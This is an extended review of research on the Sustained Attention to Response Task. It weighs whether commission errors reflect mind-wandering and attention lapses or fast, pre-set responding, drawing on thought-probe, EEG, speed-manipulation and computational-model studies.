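Comparisons between people can't show what happens at the moment of an error, so researchers use thought probes, which interrupt the task to ask people what they were thinking about, and compare performance just before different answers. Jin, Borst and van Vugt (2019) explain in *Predicting task-general mind-wandering with EEG* that researchers can't easily make someone's mind wander on cue, so they have to wait for it and detect it afterwards. According to their review, several SART studies, including one by McVay and Kane, found that people were less accurate while their minds were wandering.

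Smallwood, Davies and colleagues (2004), in *Subjective experience and the attentional lapse*, got a more complicated result. In their first experiment, 21 people pressed for pairs of grey squares and held back if either square was white. The pace was much slower than in the standard SART. After every 20 pairs the word STOP appeared, and participants said what they had just been thinking. About 44% of the answers had nothing to do with the task.

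People who reported many unrelated thoughts on a questionnaire after the task made about three times as many errors in blocks that ended with an unrelated thought as in other blocks. People who reported few such thoughts made fewer errors in blocks that ended with one than in other blocks. Smallwood and colleagues suggest that an error usually brings people's attention back to the task, so they are thinking about it again by the time of the probe, but that very absent-minded people may not notice the error.

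The third experiment used no thought probes, because probes might themselves encourage mind-wandering. Forty-one people did a SART with digits, at either a slow pace or one close to the standard, and filled in a questionnaire about their thoughts at the end. At the slow pace with rare no-go trials, people who reported many unrelated thoughts responded about 50 milliseconds faster just before an error than people who reported few (323 against 375). At the faster pace there was no reliable difference, and those who reported many unrelated thoughts were slower on average (323 against 307). This is a problem for the attention-lapse account, because most SART studies use the faster pace.

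Unrelated thoughts did not predict how many errors people made overall in any of the three experiments. Thoughts about one's own performance were a better predictor. At the faster pace with rare no-go trials, people who had many such thoughts made errors on 51% of no-go trials, compared with 21% for people who had few. The samples were small and the researchers divided them in many ways, so some of these patterns may be due to chance. Smallwood and colleagues also say they are not claiming that unrelated thoughts cause the errors.

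*Predicting lapses of attention with sleep-like slow waves* (Andrillon, Burns and colleagues, 2021) provides the clearest evidence for the attention-lapse account. In the study, 26 people did the SART with digits and with faces, where they had to hold back their response to a smile. Every 30 to 70 seconds, the researchers stopped the task and asked whether the person had been focused on it, thinking about something else, or thinking about nothing (mind-blanking).

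Participants said they were focused at about 48% of the probes, and they made errors on about a third of no-go trials. The error rate was 21 percentage points higher in the 20 seconds before a report of mind-wandering than before a report of focus, and 17 points higher before a report of mind-blanking. These figures allow a rough estimate of how the errors divide among the three states, if the periods before the probes were typical of the whole session.

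| Reported state | Share of probes | Estimated commission error rate | Estimated share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focused on the task | 48% | 23% | 33% |
| Mind-wandering | 39% | 44% | 52% |
| Mind-blanking | 12% | 40% | 15% |

Two thirds of the errors fell in periods when people said they weren't focused. But lapses didn't necessarily cause all of those errors, because people also make errors when focused. If participants had made errors at the focused rate throughout, their overall rate would have dropped from about 34% to 23%. So even if the whole association is causal, lapses would explain only about three errors in ten. The true share could be higher if people often claimed to be focused when they weren't, or lower if making an error led some of them to report a lapse.

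Mind-wandering also doesn't seem to explain why people speed up before errors. In a study by Andrillon and colleagues, participants pressed only 2.5 milliseconds sooner before reporting mind-wandering than before reporting focus, with a plausible range from about 10 milliseconds sooner to 5 later. They pressed about 19 milliseconds later when they reported thinking about nothing than when they reported focus. They also missed more go trials when mind-wandering than when focused, and missed the most when thinking about nothing.

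### Signs of a lapse in the brain

Brain recordings can help because they don't depend on people describing their own thoughts correctly, and the evidence for perceptual decoupling comes largely from them. When a picture or digit appears, electrodes on the scalp pick up a series of small voltage changes. The earliest, within about 200 milliseconds, reflect the first stages of seeing, and a later one, at about 300 milliseconds, is the response that is weaker just before errors. According to Jin and colleagues' summary of the research, both the early and the late responses are smaller during mind-wandering. Some researchers think the brain damps down incoming information to protect the train of thought, though Jin and colleagues call this speculative.

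The recordings still show a response to the digit during mind-wandering, though a smaller one. This suggests that people whose minds are wandering take in less of the digit, or take it in less thoroughly, which is compatible with recognising the 3 a little too late. The recordings don't establish that they fail to identify it.

Mind-wandering might also cause errors when a person registers the digit correctly, by using the mental resources they need to stop the press. Jin and colleagues cite a brain-scanning study by Christoff and others, which found that regions involved in deliberate control are active during mind-wandering.

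Andrillon and colleagues looked instead for slow waves, large swings in the brain's electrical activity, one to four per second, that normally appear as people fall asleep. They found them at individual electrodes in people who were awake and hadn't been deprived of sleep. At the front of the head, the waves were more common before people reported mind-wandering or mind-blanking than before they reported being focused. Waves in the last five seconds before a report predicted it best. The waves also became more common as the task went on and when people felt less alert.

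Waves at the front of the head were associated with faster presses and more commission errors, while waves at the back were associated with slower presses and more missed go trials. Andrillon and colleagues propose that small parts of the brain briefly go offline, as in sleep, and that the effect depends on which part does. The front of the brain helps to restrain actions, so a lapse there would let the press go ahead. A lapse further back, where the brain turns what it sees into movement, would delay or prevent the press. This would explain how fatigue can make the same person both hasty and sluggish, which is hard to explain if a lapse has only one effect.

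The timing leaves some doubt about cause and effect. When Andrillon and colleagues compared individual trials, they counted any wave that occurred during the second or so that the digit or face was on screen. People usually press well before that time is up, so some of the waves may have followed the press. The waves looked different from the brain's ordinary responses to stimuli and presses, but the researchers concede that they couldn't fully separate the two. They also expect the link to weaken or disappear in people who are wide awake and interested in what they are doing.

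### Degrees of disengagement

A single label such as "lapse" may cover several conditions. *Anatomy of an error* (2009) sets out a model with three states of increasing disengagement, each with its own sign in the record of key presses:

| State | What happens | Sign in the SART |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrent task inattention | Attention to the current digit wavers | Response times become more variable |
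| Generic task inattention | The person loses touch with the task more generally and presses by routine | Anticipations: presses too early to be a response to the digit |
| Response disengagement | The person stops responding for a moment | Omission errors |

The researchers tested the model by examining, trial by trial, which signs tended to come before and after errors and successes. The sequences largely matched their predictions. The researchers also found that people often move between states very abruptly, so a lapse need not begin gradually.

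Some later findings fit the model. In the study by Andrillon and colleagues, people missed go trials most often when they reported thinking about nothing, as one would expect if a blank mind is close to full disengagement. But the three signs that the model links to lapses of attention can also have other causes. A participant who alternates between hurrying and being careful will have variable response times. One who decides to tap along with the rhythm will produce anticipations, and one who hesitates over a digit may miss the moment to press.

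Disengaged people may also fail in different ways depending on what the task usually requires. Ray and Witchel use the term "passive strategy" for slow responses combined with more errors. This differs from the usual trade-off between speed and accuracy, in which hasty people are fast and inaccurate and cautious people are slow and accurate. The passive pattern appeared in their condition with very rare go trials, where the errors were missed presses. Participants rated their effort, caution and passivity after each block, and they rated this condition the most passive.

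So people who disengage may fall back on whatever they have mostly been doing, which is pressing in the standard SART and not pressing when presses are rare. The study can't establish this. People who have hardly pressed a key for several minutes may call themselves passive because they did so little, and they would be slow to make an unexpected press even if they were paying attention.

### Thoughts about the task

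Wilson and colleagues offer the most direct evidence against mind-wandering as the cause. After each of their four runs, students filled in a questionnaire about their thoughts during it. If rare no-go trials cause errors by letting the mind wander, thoughts unrelated to the task should have increased along with the errors. If anything, they became slightly less common, while thoughts about the task increased. In a comparison of each student's four runs, errors correlated at 0.30 with thoughts about the task and at −0.19 with unrelated thoughts, and only the first correlation was significant.

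This counts against the idea that rare no-go trials cause errors by making people daydream, but it is much weaker evidence about what causes individual errors. The four runs had different proportions of go trials, which may have raised errors and task-related thoughts separately, as Wilson and colleagues acknowledge. The questionnaire also covered more than four minutes at once, so a student who drifted off for ten seconds, pressed on a no-go picture and then worried about the mistake for a minute would mostly report thinking about the task.

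Differences between the students suggest a different explanation. Those who thought more about the task made fewer errors overall (a correlation of −0.40), and those with more unrelated thoughts also tended to make fewer errors (−0.36, just short of significance). So the students who reported the fewest thoughts of either kind made the most errors, which is roughly what the mindlessness version predicts. But there were only 28 students, and Smallwood and colleagues, using the same questionnaire, had found more errors among people who thought a lot about their performance, so neither result is a safe basis for a theory.

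Chen and colleagues looked more closely at speed. Their 77 participants had to press for every letter from A to Y except C, at a rate of one letter every two seconds. Each block of 25 letters contained one C and ended with participants rating how focused they had just been, from 1 (completely wandering) to 7 (very focused). The researchers compared the five presses before each C and the five before each rating.

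| Five presses before | Average response time (milliseconds) | Variability |
|---|---|---|
| Holding back correctly for the C | 412 | 0.19 |
| Wrongly pressing for the C | 376 | 0.21 |
| A rating of focused | 386 | 0.21 |
| A rating of wandering | 396 | 0.35 |

People pressed 36 milliseconds sooner before an error than before a success. Before reporting mind-wandering, they pressed slightly later than before reporting focus, but this difference was not significant. Their response times were also much more variable before they reported mind-wandering, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean. Errors and mind-wandering are therefore preceded by different patterns of response times, which is hard to reconcile with one simply causing the other.

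Greater variability could still lead to errors without any change in average speed. If response times followed a normal curve, the figures in the table would imply that about 24% of presses took under 300 milliseconds when people's minds were wandering, compared with 14% when they were focused. A person whose mind was wandering would then make more very fast presses and more very slow ones, and would press by mistake if a C appeared during a fast one. But response times actually have a long tail of slow presses, so the difference among fast presses is probably smaller. We can't tell from these averages whether it is large enough to matter.

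### Can the error cause the wandering?

An error may make people wonder how they are doing, feel annoyed, or give up for a while. *Anatomy of an error* reports links in both directions, with mind-wandering leading to errors and errors leading to what it calls reactive mind-wandering. Smallwood and colleagues likewise interpret thoughts about performance as a response to finding the task difficult. That would explain why such thoughts are associated with errors more consistently than daydreams are.

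An error may also change what people report without changing what they were thinking. Participants notice nearly all their errors, and someone who has just pressed on a 3 has reason to conclude that her mind was wandering. *Mind-Wandering or Task-Unrelated Thought Reports May Be a Response to Performance* raises this possibility.

How well these studies can show that mind-wandering causes errors depends heavily on when the probe came. In the SART that Jin and colleagues used, every probe came straight after a no-go trial, so people described their thoughts just after succeeding or failing. Chen and colleagues left 20 to 40 seconds between the C and the rating, so the error was less likely to influence the rating, but the rating is weak evidence of the person's state when the C appeared. Andrillon and colleagues interrupted people at unpredictable moments and found the same pattern whether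 they examined the preceding 20 seconds or only the preceding 10. Even so, an error eight seconds before a probe could have set off the mind-wandering the person reported.

Fatigue and boredom could cause both mind-wandering and commission errors. Smallwood and colleagues found somewhat more unrelated thoughts in the second half of a session, and commission errors often rise over a long session too. The two would then be correlated even if neither affected the other.

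Brain activity recorded before the no-go digit appears is better evidence, because an error can't affect what happened before it. The brain responds more weakly to go trials just before an error, but hurrying could explain this just as well as mind-wandering could.

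## Is the error a lapse of attention or the price of responding fast?

People make fewer commission errors when something slows them down, so at least some of the errors result from responding fast. But modest slowing leaves most of the errors in place, and people who make more errors than expected for their speed also do worse on a separate test of attention. Researchers on both sides now accept that errors can have more than one cause, and they mainly disagree about which cause is more common.

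The argument that fast responding causes the errors comes largely from psychologist William Helton and his collaborators. They argue that people in the SART see the 3 perfectly well but have pressed so often that the movement starts before they can stop it. Helton, Kern and colleagues (2009) concluded in *Conscious thought and the sustained attention to response task* that the SART measures impulsive responding better than sustained attention. Bedi relays a report from Helton's laboratory that participants often remembered being fully aware of the 3 but unable to stop their hand. The distinction matters in practice because extra time would help someone who recognises the 3 slightly too late, but not someone who never takes it in.

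Helton's group also doubts that a missed go trial means the person has stopped attending. Helton suggests that people sometimes skip a press on purpose, as a short rest that makes it easier to hold back later. In an experiment that Bedi describes, participants received warning cues of varying reliability. If inattention caused missed go trials, reliable warnings should have reduced them, but participants missed more with reliable warnings than with unreliable ones or none. That fits Helton's suggestion, although a warning may also make people hesitate. Deliberate rests would not easily explain why Andrillon and colleagues found that people missed the most presses when they reported thinking about nothing.

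### Changing people's speed

People who press faster make more errors. Error rates and response times correlated at −0.61 among the 36 participants that Helton and colleagues tested, and Wilson and colleagues describe this pattern as typical of the SART. But the correlation fits both explanations, because someone who has stopped reading the digits can also press sooner. Researchers have therefore changed people's speed to see how it affects their errors.

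The simplest way to test whether responding fast causes the errors is to ask people to slow down. *Enhancing SART Validity by Statistically Controlling Speed-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (Seli, Jonker and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed an experiment in which 30 students received the usual instructions and another 30 were told to respond slowly and accurately. Students with the usual instructions took 351 milliseconds per press and made errors on 45% of no-go trials, compared with 438 milliseconds and 32% for those told to go slowly. With groups of this size, the true reduction in errors could be anywhere from about 1 to 25 percentage points.

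Seli and colleagues then tested whether slower pressing could explain the whole reduction. After they adjusted for each person's average response time, the remaining difference between the groups was not significant. In another analysis, they estimated that slower pressing had lowered the error rate by 16 points, slightly more than the 13-point difference between the groups.

These adjustments can't separate the effect of speed from the effects of whatever else the instruction changed. The experimenters assigned each student an instruction but left response times up to the student. A student told to respond "slowly and accurately" may also try harder to read each digit. If trying harder makes people both slower and more accurate, the improvement in accuracy will be wrongly attributed to slower responding.

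Seli and colleagues also reanalysed a comparison without that instruction, in which 48 students did the SART once with printed digits and once with spoken ones. The students responded 65 milliseconds later to spoken digits and made errors on 34% of no-go trials, compared with 40% for printed digits. Adjusting for response time again made the difference in errors non-significant. However, a spoken digit takes time to hear, so the two versions differed in more than the students' willingness to hurry.

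Time pressure has the opposite effect. *Cumulative Dopamine Genetic Score predicts behavioral and electrophysiological correlates of response inhibition* reports on 128 people who did a go/no-go task under two time limits. With less time, they pressed only 9 milliseconds sooner, but their error rate rose from 29% to 33%. Faster individuals again made more errors under both limits, with correlations of about −0.4 between response time and error rate.

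### Making people wait

Experimenters have controlled when participants press, to slow them down more than an instruction can. *A methodological note on evaluating performance in a sustained-attention-to-response task*, from the same group as the go-slow experiment, reports that commission errors fell substantially when people delayed their presses until about 800 milliseconds after the digit appeared. According to Bedi, participants in that study had to press in time with a tone. They made errors on 15% of no-go trials when the tone came 600 milliseconds after the digit and on 5% when it came 800 milliseconds after.

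Tones that came within 400 milliseconds of the digit didn't reduce errors. With a tone at 400 milliseconds, people pressed in under 350 milliseconds on average, about as early as in the ordinary task. Bedi infers that a delay reduces errors only if people press later than 500 milliseconds, or at least 100 milliseconds later than they otherwise would. The go-slow instruction reduced errors without meeting either condition, so these figures can't be firm thresholds.

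The attention-lapse account can also explain why waiting helps. Someone whose attention is elsewhere when the digit appears might notice it during the 250 milliseconds before it disappears, and delaying the press gives them time to withhold it. In *Perceptual decoupling or trigger happiness*, Bedi, Russell and Helton (2024) tried to prevent this late noticing by showing each digit only about as long as people need to recognise it, but delays still reduced errors.

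Bedi describes what appear to be the same experiments in more detail. In one, each digit appeared for 50 milliseconds, and participants had to wait until the lines of the mask thickened before they pressed. Different groups waited for 150, 250, 450 or 650 milliseconds after the digit appeared. A wait of 150 milliseconds made no detectable difference. The error rate was about 21% with a wait of 250 milliseconds, compared with roughly 40% in a group that didn't have to wait, and longer waits brought no further improvement. Some participants in the groups with long waits held back when the 3 appeared but then pressed when the mask changed.

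Bedi suggests that people may fail to take in the digit on very few no-go trials, because the error rate was only 5% with a tone at 800 milliseconds. This inference assumes that the tone changes only the timing of the press, but matching each press to a tone may also keep people more attentive than pressing at their own pace. The low error rate therefore shows that people rarely miss the digit when there is a tone, but they could miss it more often in the standard task.

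### A digit that disappears

A digit shown for only 50 milliseconds might linger in visual memory after it leaves the screen, so in the experiment that reversed the rule, Bedi and colleagues followed each digit with a mask of line segments resembling parts of the digits. They divided 78 people into four groups. Two groups did the standard SART, and two pressed only for the 3. One group of each kind could press at once, while the other had to wait until the lines of the mask became thinner, 450 milliseconds after the digit appeared.

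Under these conditions, waiting should help someone who registered the digit but would otherwise have pressed too soon to use the information. It shouldn't help someone who failed to register the digit, because the digit would no longer be visible.

| | Press at once | Wait 450 milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SART: wrongly pressed for a 3 | 38% | 26% |
| Reversed task: missed a 3 | about 6% | about 6% |
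| Reversed task: wrongly pressed for another digit | under 1% | under 1% |

In the standard SART, the wait made people less inclined to press but did not significantly change their sensitivity. Bedi and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data were about 40,000 times more likely if the wait changed response bias than if it didn't. For sensitivity, the data were 2.86 times more likely if the wait made no difference, which researchers usually count as weak evidence for no effect. In the reversed task, the wait had no detectable effect on either measure.

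Bedi and colleagues concluded that most errors come from being too ready to press, which they call "trigger happiness". They argue that people are unlikely to overlook the rare digit much more often in the standard SART than in the reversed task. If anything, inattention is less risky in the reversed task, because a person who ignores the screen and never presses is still right on eight trials out of nine.

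This comparison is strong evidence that people can usually recognise the 3, even after a 50-millisecond display. It is weaker evidence about milder inattention. In the reversed task, as in older vigilance tasks, the 3 might trigger a press even in someone who is barely attending, and the same person might not be attending enough to stop a routine press in the standard task.

Bedi points out that Robertson and colleagues originally attributed the errors to a lapse in people's control of their own responses, which is why the task's name refers to attention "to response". Later researchers linked the errors to perceptual decoupling. The reversed task is strong evidence against the idea that people usually fail to register the 3, but it does little to weaken the original explanation.

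### Can pressing without looking resemble bias?

The shift in response bias is also harder to interpret than it seems, because the formulas produce values for d′ and c even when someone presses without looking and weighs no evidence.

Take a person who presses on 99% of go trials and 5% of no-go trials when reading the digits. Suppose this person presses without looking on 35% of all trials and reads the digit on the rest. The overall rates of pressing are then:

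H = 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.99 ≈ 0.994

F = 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.05 ≈ 0.38

The table shows how this changes the two measures. In the last row, the person is assumed to press without looking on 22% of trials, which is enough to lower the error rate to 26%.

| Trials on which the person presses without looking | Commission error rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 4.0 | −0.3 |
| 35% | 38% | 2.8 | −1.1 |
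| 22% | 26% | 3.1 | −0.9 |

When the person presses without looking on 35% of trials, c falls sharply, so they appear strongly biased towards pressing. The error rate matches the 38% that Bedi and colleagues found in the standard SART without a wait, and the d′ of 2.8 is close to the 2.7 average of their two standard groups. The person who always looks has a d′ close to the reversed groups' d′, which was above 4.

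If only bias had changed, d′ should have been the same in the standard and reversed tasks, because both used the same digits and mask. Pressing without looking explains the lower d′ in the standard task, although d′ can also change without a real change in sensitivity when signal detection theory's assumptions about the evidence don't hold. Not every study finds this difference. *Manipulating perceptual parameters in a continuous performance task* reports that changing a test of sustained attention into a go/no-go task mainly altered response bias.

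If the wait had merely made people look more often, d′ should have risen from 2.8 to about 3.1, whereas it should have stayed the same if the wait had only made them more cautious. The argument against unnoticed digits therefore depends on d′ not having risen. But with groups of about 20 people, the published tests imply a standard error of roughly 0.25 for the comparison, so they could easily have missed a true rise of 0.3.

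The two explanations' predictions differ by fewer than two missed presses per person. Both allow the error rate to fall from 38% to 26%. If people merely looked more often, the number of go trials they missed would rise from about 1.3 to 1.6 out of 200. If they became more cautious and nothing else changed, it would rise to about 3.3.

The size of the shift in c better supports the idea that people became more cautious. Looking more often would move c by only 0.2 in this example. The published tests imply that the wait moved c by nearly two standard deviations, and a shift of 0.2 is usually smaller than that because people vary so much in how readily they press. The people who waited probably also missed more go trials, as cautious people would. The wait alone is less likely to explain those misses, because it didn't make people miss more threes in the reversed task.

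People who press without looking may have let their minds wander, or they may have decided that it isn't worth waiting to read every digit when eight out of nine call for a press. Bedi found that wrong presses came about 50 to 75 milliseconds sooner than correct ones in the groups that didn't have to wait, which suggests that people often began to press before they had identified the digit. Formal models of the task can produce such presses without any lapse of attention.

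### What remains after controlling for speed

If some errors come from haste and others from lapses, a person's raw error count mixes the two. Seli and colleagues argue that this can hide a link between errors and attention, and they tested the idea with a second task. Participants heard 900 tones, one every 1.3 seconds, and tried to press a key exactly as each tone sounded. Earlier work had found that people's timing becomes more irregular when they report mind wandering.

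The 108 students in the analysis also did a long version of the SART, with 70 no-go trials. Their commission errors correlated at only 0.13 with irregular timing in the tone task, which was not significant. Once Seli and colleagues controlled for how fast each student pressed in the SART, the correlation rose to 0.31 and became significant.

Suppose two students each press on half of the no-go trials, but one takes 300 milliseconds per press and the other takes 450. The fast student makes about as many errors as one would expect at that pace. The slow student has more time to read each digit, so something other than haste probably causes many of their errors. Controlling for speed identifies students like the slow one, who make more errors than others who press at the same pace.

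The calculation depends on faster students making more errors. At least one online copy of the paper gives the correlation between errors and response times as 0.77, without a minus sign, but the other figures show that it must be −0.77. If r is that correlation, and response times correlated at 0.09 with irregular timing, the controlled correlation is

(0.13 − 0.09r) / √(1 − r²)

which gives 0.31 when r is −0.77 and only about 0.10 when r is 0.77.

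The result supports a role for attention but doesn't show how large that role is. After the adjustment, errors account for about 10% of the variation in timing (a correlation of 0.31). Students who pressed slowly in the SART also timed their presses less regularly, once the analysis controlled for errors (a correlation of 0.29). So the students with irregular timing tended to be both slower and less accurate. Lapses of attention could cause that combination, but so could making little effort in two long, dull tasks.

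In *The Attention-Lapse and Motor Decoupling accounts of SART performance*, Seli (2016) retested the link between SART performance and attention lapses and found that it remained after controlling for the tendency to press before one can stop. He concluded that both accounts are correct and that the SART is a valid measure of lapses. The remaining correlation isn't enough to show that the measure is valid, because errors can partly reflect attention and still be a poor guide to how often a particular person's attention lapses.

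### What each side now concedes

Shelat and Giesbrecht replied to the claim that perceptual decoupling is unlikely in the SART. They pointed out that the brain responds more weakly around errors and during mind-wandering, and that people with a larger reduction in one case tend to have a larger reduction in the other. They also described further memory tests by DeBettencourt and colleagues, who sometimes asked participants to report the colours they had seen on the previous trial. Participants remembered the colours less well after an error on a rare trial than after a correct response.

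Making an error might itself disrupt memory, so DeBettencourt and colleagues also tested memory only after common trials, again using response times to pick out inattentive moments. According to Shelat and Giesbrecht, these tests rule out disruption by errors. The findings are good evidence that people sometimes take in less of what they see during the SART. They don't show how many commission errors this causes, and Shelat and Giesbrecht agree that errors can have other causes.

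Seli and colleagues also accept that response speed distorts the usual error count, but they don't conclude that every SART study is invalid. They recommend reanalysing old results to account for speed, especially where a treatment or disorder might change how fast people press. For example, a training course that appears to improve attention may only have taught people to slow down.

Bedi and colleagues accept that perceptual decoupling may occur in the SART, but less often than the number of errors would suggest. Bedi goes further and calls both accounts "in a sense correct". In his view, information about the digit fails to guide the response, as the decoupling account holds, but only because it arrives too late to stop the press. He also leaves open whether inattention makes a prepared press harder to restrain. If it does, mind wandering could cause an error even when the person recognises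 the 3.

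## What process could produce the error, step by step?

Researchers have built computer models that perform the SART and make errors as people do. In one, people choose on each trial between pressing at once and reading the digit first. In another, a press timed to the pace of the task competes with a decision about the digit. In a third, people move in and out of attention at fixed rates. Each model reproduces some but not all of the findings about commission errors.

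### Click or check

Peebles and Bothell published their model in 2004, using ACT-R, a computer framework for simulating human thinking. Bedi (2015), in *The Effects of Response Probability on Commission Errors*, describes its two strategies. "Encode and click" means pressing as soon as anything appears on the screen. "Encode and check" means identifying the digit first and pressing only if it calls for a press. The simulated person repeats these steps on every trial:

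1. A digit appears, and the person picks whichever strategy currently seems more useful, with some random variation.
2. The person either presses at once or takes longer and identifies the digit.
3. The outcome and the time taken go into the record for that strategy, which makes it seem more or less useful next time.

ACT-R calculates usefulness as

U = P·G − C

where P is the strategy's chance of success, G is the value of a success and C is the time the strategy takes. G is also in seconds, so it expresses how much time a correct trial is worth to the person.

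As an illustration, suppose that checking takes 0.1 seconds longer than clicking and is always right. If a share q of the trials are no-go, clicking is right on the remaining 1 − q. The two strategies are then worth

click: (1 − q)G − C

check: G − (C + 0.1)

and clicking wins whenever q times G is less than 0.1 seconds.

| Share of no-go trials | Clicking wins if a correct trial is worth less than |
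|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 seconds |
| 11% | 0.9 seconds |
| 1% | 10 seconds |

Someone willing to spend half a second to get a trial right would therefore check when half the trials are no-go, but click without checking in the standard SART. Because of the random variation in step 1, people close to the dividing line use both strategies. If checking never fails, the commission error rate is the share of trials on which the person clicks without checking. The usual error rate of 30 to 50% would then mean that people click without checking on 30 to 50% of trials.

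Bedi tested the model by changing how often clicking without looking would be wrong, without changing how rare the no-go digit was. Participants pressed one key for digits below 5 and another for digits above 5, and held back for the 5, which still made up 11% of trials. Always pressing the more common key would be wrong on 20% of trials if the split between the keys was 90–10 and 38% if it was 70–30. If the split was even, always pressing either key would be wrong on 56% of trials, compared with 11% in the standard task. Clicking without looking should therefore become more tempting as one key becomes more common. Across three experiments with 80 students, commission errors dropped sharply when the keys were equally common and rose as one key became more common, as the model predicts.

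The rarity of the no-go digit can't explain these differences, because it never changed. But having to choose between two keys also forces people to attend to each digit, and Bedi accepts that the rise in errors could also fit Robertson and colleagues' original explanation.

Wilson and colleagues say the model reproduces the relationship between response times and commission errors. But Hawkins, Mittner and colleagues (2019) write in *Modeling distracted performance* that it produces about the right number of errors of both kinds without meaningful differences in response times.

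The worked example suggests that large differences in response time would be hard to get, because a click is only 100 milliseconds faster than a check. Uninjured people in the 1997 study pressed 49 milliseconds sooner before errors than before successes. To produce that difference, a person would have to click on 49 percentage points more of the trials before errors than of those before successes.

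A single error also changes a long record very little. If someone has clicked 20 times with two failures and values a correct trial at 0.9 seconds, another failure lowers their success rate from 90% to 86% and the usefulness of clicking by about 0.04 seconds. After 100 clicks with ten failures, the same error lowers the usefulness by less than 0.01 seconds. Unless recent trials count for more than old ones, an error late in the session would hardly slow anyone down.

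Later researchers added mind-wandering to the model. Van Vugt and colleagues gave it a distracted state, in which one memory leads to another until something brings the task back to mind. According to Hawkins and colleagues, this version makes far fewer errors than people do, and its response times vary too little. They say Hiatt and Trafton's version matches the frequency of mind-wandering but fails to reproduce some features of the error rates and doesn't predict response times.

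### A race against the rhythm

Hawkins and colleagues propose that in a steadily paced task, the start of each trial comes to trigger a press by itself, whatever the digit. They call this an "insurance policy" against mind-wandering, since pressing in rhythm is right on 89% of trials. In their version of the SART, a small cross appears a quarter of a second before each digit and acts as the trigger. Each trial then runs as follows:

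1. The cross appears and starts a timer for the rhythmic press. How long the timer runs varies from trial to trial.
2. The digit appears. Evidence for pressing and evidence for holding back build up separately, at speeds that also vary from trial to trial.
3. The person presses if the timer or the evidence for pressing finishes first, and holds back if the evidence for holding back finishes first.

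A commission error can happen in two ways. The timer may run out and trigger a press before the person has decided anything, or the evidence for pressing may build up faster than the evidence for holding back, even though the digit is a 3.

The researchers developed the model on data from 19 students, who each did 720 trials. Every student sometimes pressed within 150 milliseconds of the digit, which is generally too soon for any decision about it. The distribution of response times also rose gradually to its peak, whereas in most decision tasks it begins abruptly. Fast presses were equally likely on go and no-go trials. For almost every student, the response times for errors matched those for correct presses up to a certain point, and no errors were slower than that.

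Ordinary decision models, which lack the timer, fitted these data badly. Hawkins and colleagues compared the models on a score that falls as fit improves and rises with complexity. A difference of 10 counts as strong evidence for the lower-scoring model.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Decision racing against a rhythmic timer | −26,984 |
| Decision on some trials, a timed response that ignores the digit on others | −26,912 |
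| Decision only, with a bias towards pressing | −19,757 |
| Decision only | −19,396 |

The large gap between the upper and lower pairs is good evidence that some presses don't depend on the digit. A bias towards pressing, at least in this simple form, can't explain those presses.

The smaller gap between the top two models is less informative. The runner-up resembles click-or-check, because the person either uses the digit or ignores it. But the researchers assumed that people who ignore the digit hold back half the time, when in the SART they would almost always press. That assumption puts the runner-up at a disadvantage, yet it still came close to the top model. A version in which people who ignore the digit always press would be a fairer comparison.

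The fitted values also suggest that the timer isn't the main source of errors. In a second experiment, with a steady pace, the typical timer would run out about half a second after the digit appeared, by which time most people have already pressed or decided not to. A rough calculation from the group averages has the timer finishing first on about one trial in eight. The decision alone would lead to a press on more than a third of the threes, because on a 3 the evidence for pressing builds up nearly as fast as the evidence for holding back. So even in this model, most errors seem to come from the decision going the wrong way, and the model doesn't explain why that happens.

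The second experiment also tested an irregular pace. Hawkins and colleagues predicted that it would increase errors, rather than reduce them by breaking up automatic pressing, because a timer that runs less regularly will sometimes run out very early. They kept the average pace the same but varied the blank interval after each digit between 0.6 and 1.2 seconds. As predicted, the fastest presses became faster and people made more commission errors.

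In the model, the chance that the timer has run out t seconds after the cross appears is

1 − exp[−(t/m)^k]

where m sets how long the timer typically runs and k how regular it is. The fitted k was 4.75 at the steady pace and 3.67 at the irregular one, with m at 0.81 and 0.89 seconds. With these values, the timer runs out within 100 milliseconds of the digit on 1.8% of trials at the steady pace and 3.2% at the irregular pace. By 300 milliseconds, the figures are 15% and 16%. The extra early presses would thus add only a point or two to the error rate.

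The evidence for this effect is thin. The researchers analysed only the first half of each session, which left 12 people at the steady pace and 13 at the irregular one, and the plausible range for the difference in k runs from 0.04 to 2.15. The cross also appeared exactly a quarter of a second before every digit, a cue the standard SART doesn't have, so people could time their presses from it even when the pace was irregular.

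### Does the race model capture mind-wandering?

Hawkins and colleagues fitted the model without using participants' reports of their thoughts, so the reports are a partial check on it. In the first experiment, people rated their attention 20 times on a four-point scale from on-task to off-task. They pressed about 85 milliseconds sooner (plausible range 38 to 133) just before the most off-task rating than just before the most on-task one. Andrillon and colleagues had found almost no difference in speed. Comparing only the ends of the scale would enlarge any difference, but that probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement.

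According to the model, roughly four in five responses before the most on-task ratings came from the decision process, compared with just over half before the most off-task ratings. This is weaker support than it seems, because the model attributes fast presses to the timer, and people pressed faster before off-task ratings. Any model that sorted presses by speed would produce a similar result.

Students who reported more mind-wandering did not have faster or more regular timers, but the speed at which they processed the digits varied more from trial to trial, with a correlation of 0.66. In the second experiment, this correlation was 0.38, and the evidence for it was inconclusive.

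The group later took a different approach in *Generative models of behaviour and self-report during mind wandering* (Hawkins, Mittner and colleagues, 2021), using data from two decision-making studies to model performance and thought reports together as two results of the same underlying state. The best version of the model linked mind-wandering to lower sensitivity to non-target stimuli, which the researchers say goes against the common view that mind-wandering makes processing more variable. If people take in less from the stimulus when their minds wander, that would support the attention-lapse account, but the finding doesn't show how many commission errors result.

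### Too late to stop, or out of attention

Killeen (2013), in *Absent without leave; a neuroenergetic theory of mind wandering*, argues that the SART moves too fast for long lapses of attention and that most errors can be explained without a lapse. In his account, small pushes for and against a press add up, and the press occurs when the total reaches a set level. Cancelling a press takes a fixed time after the digit appears, so any earlier press goes ahead.

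He applied this to a study in which adults took 550 milliseconds per press on average and adolescents 520. The adolescents' response times varied more, so more of their presses came early. If cancelling a press takes 440 milliseconds, the model predicts errors on 14% of no-go trials for the adults and 30% for the adolescents. The actual rates were 12% and 32%.

The account would also explain why errors in the data of Hawkins and colleagues had the same response times as correct presses up to a certain point, after which there were no errors. That point would be the time people need to cancel a press. However, to fit the experiment in which some students were told to go slowly, Killeen had to set the cancelling time at 343 milliseconds. If this time can differ by about 100 milliseconds between two groups of young adults, the model is flexible enough to fit many different error rates.

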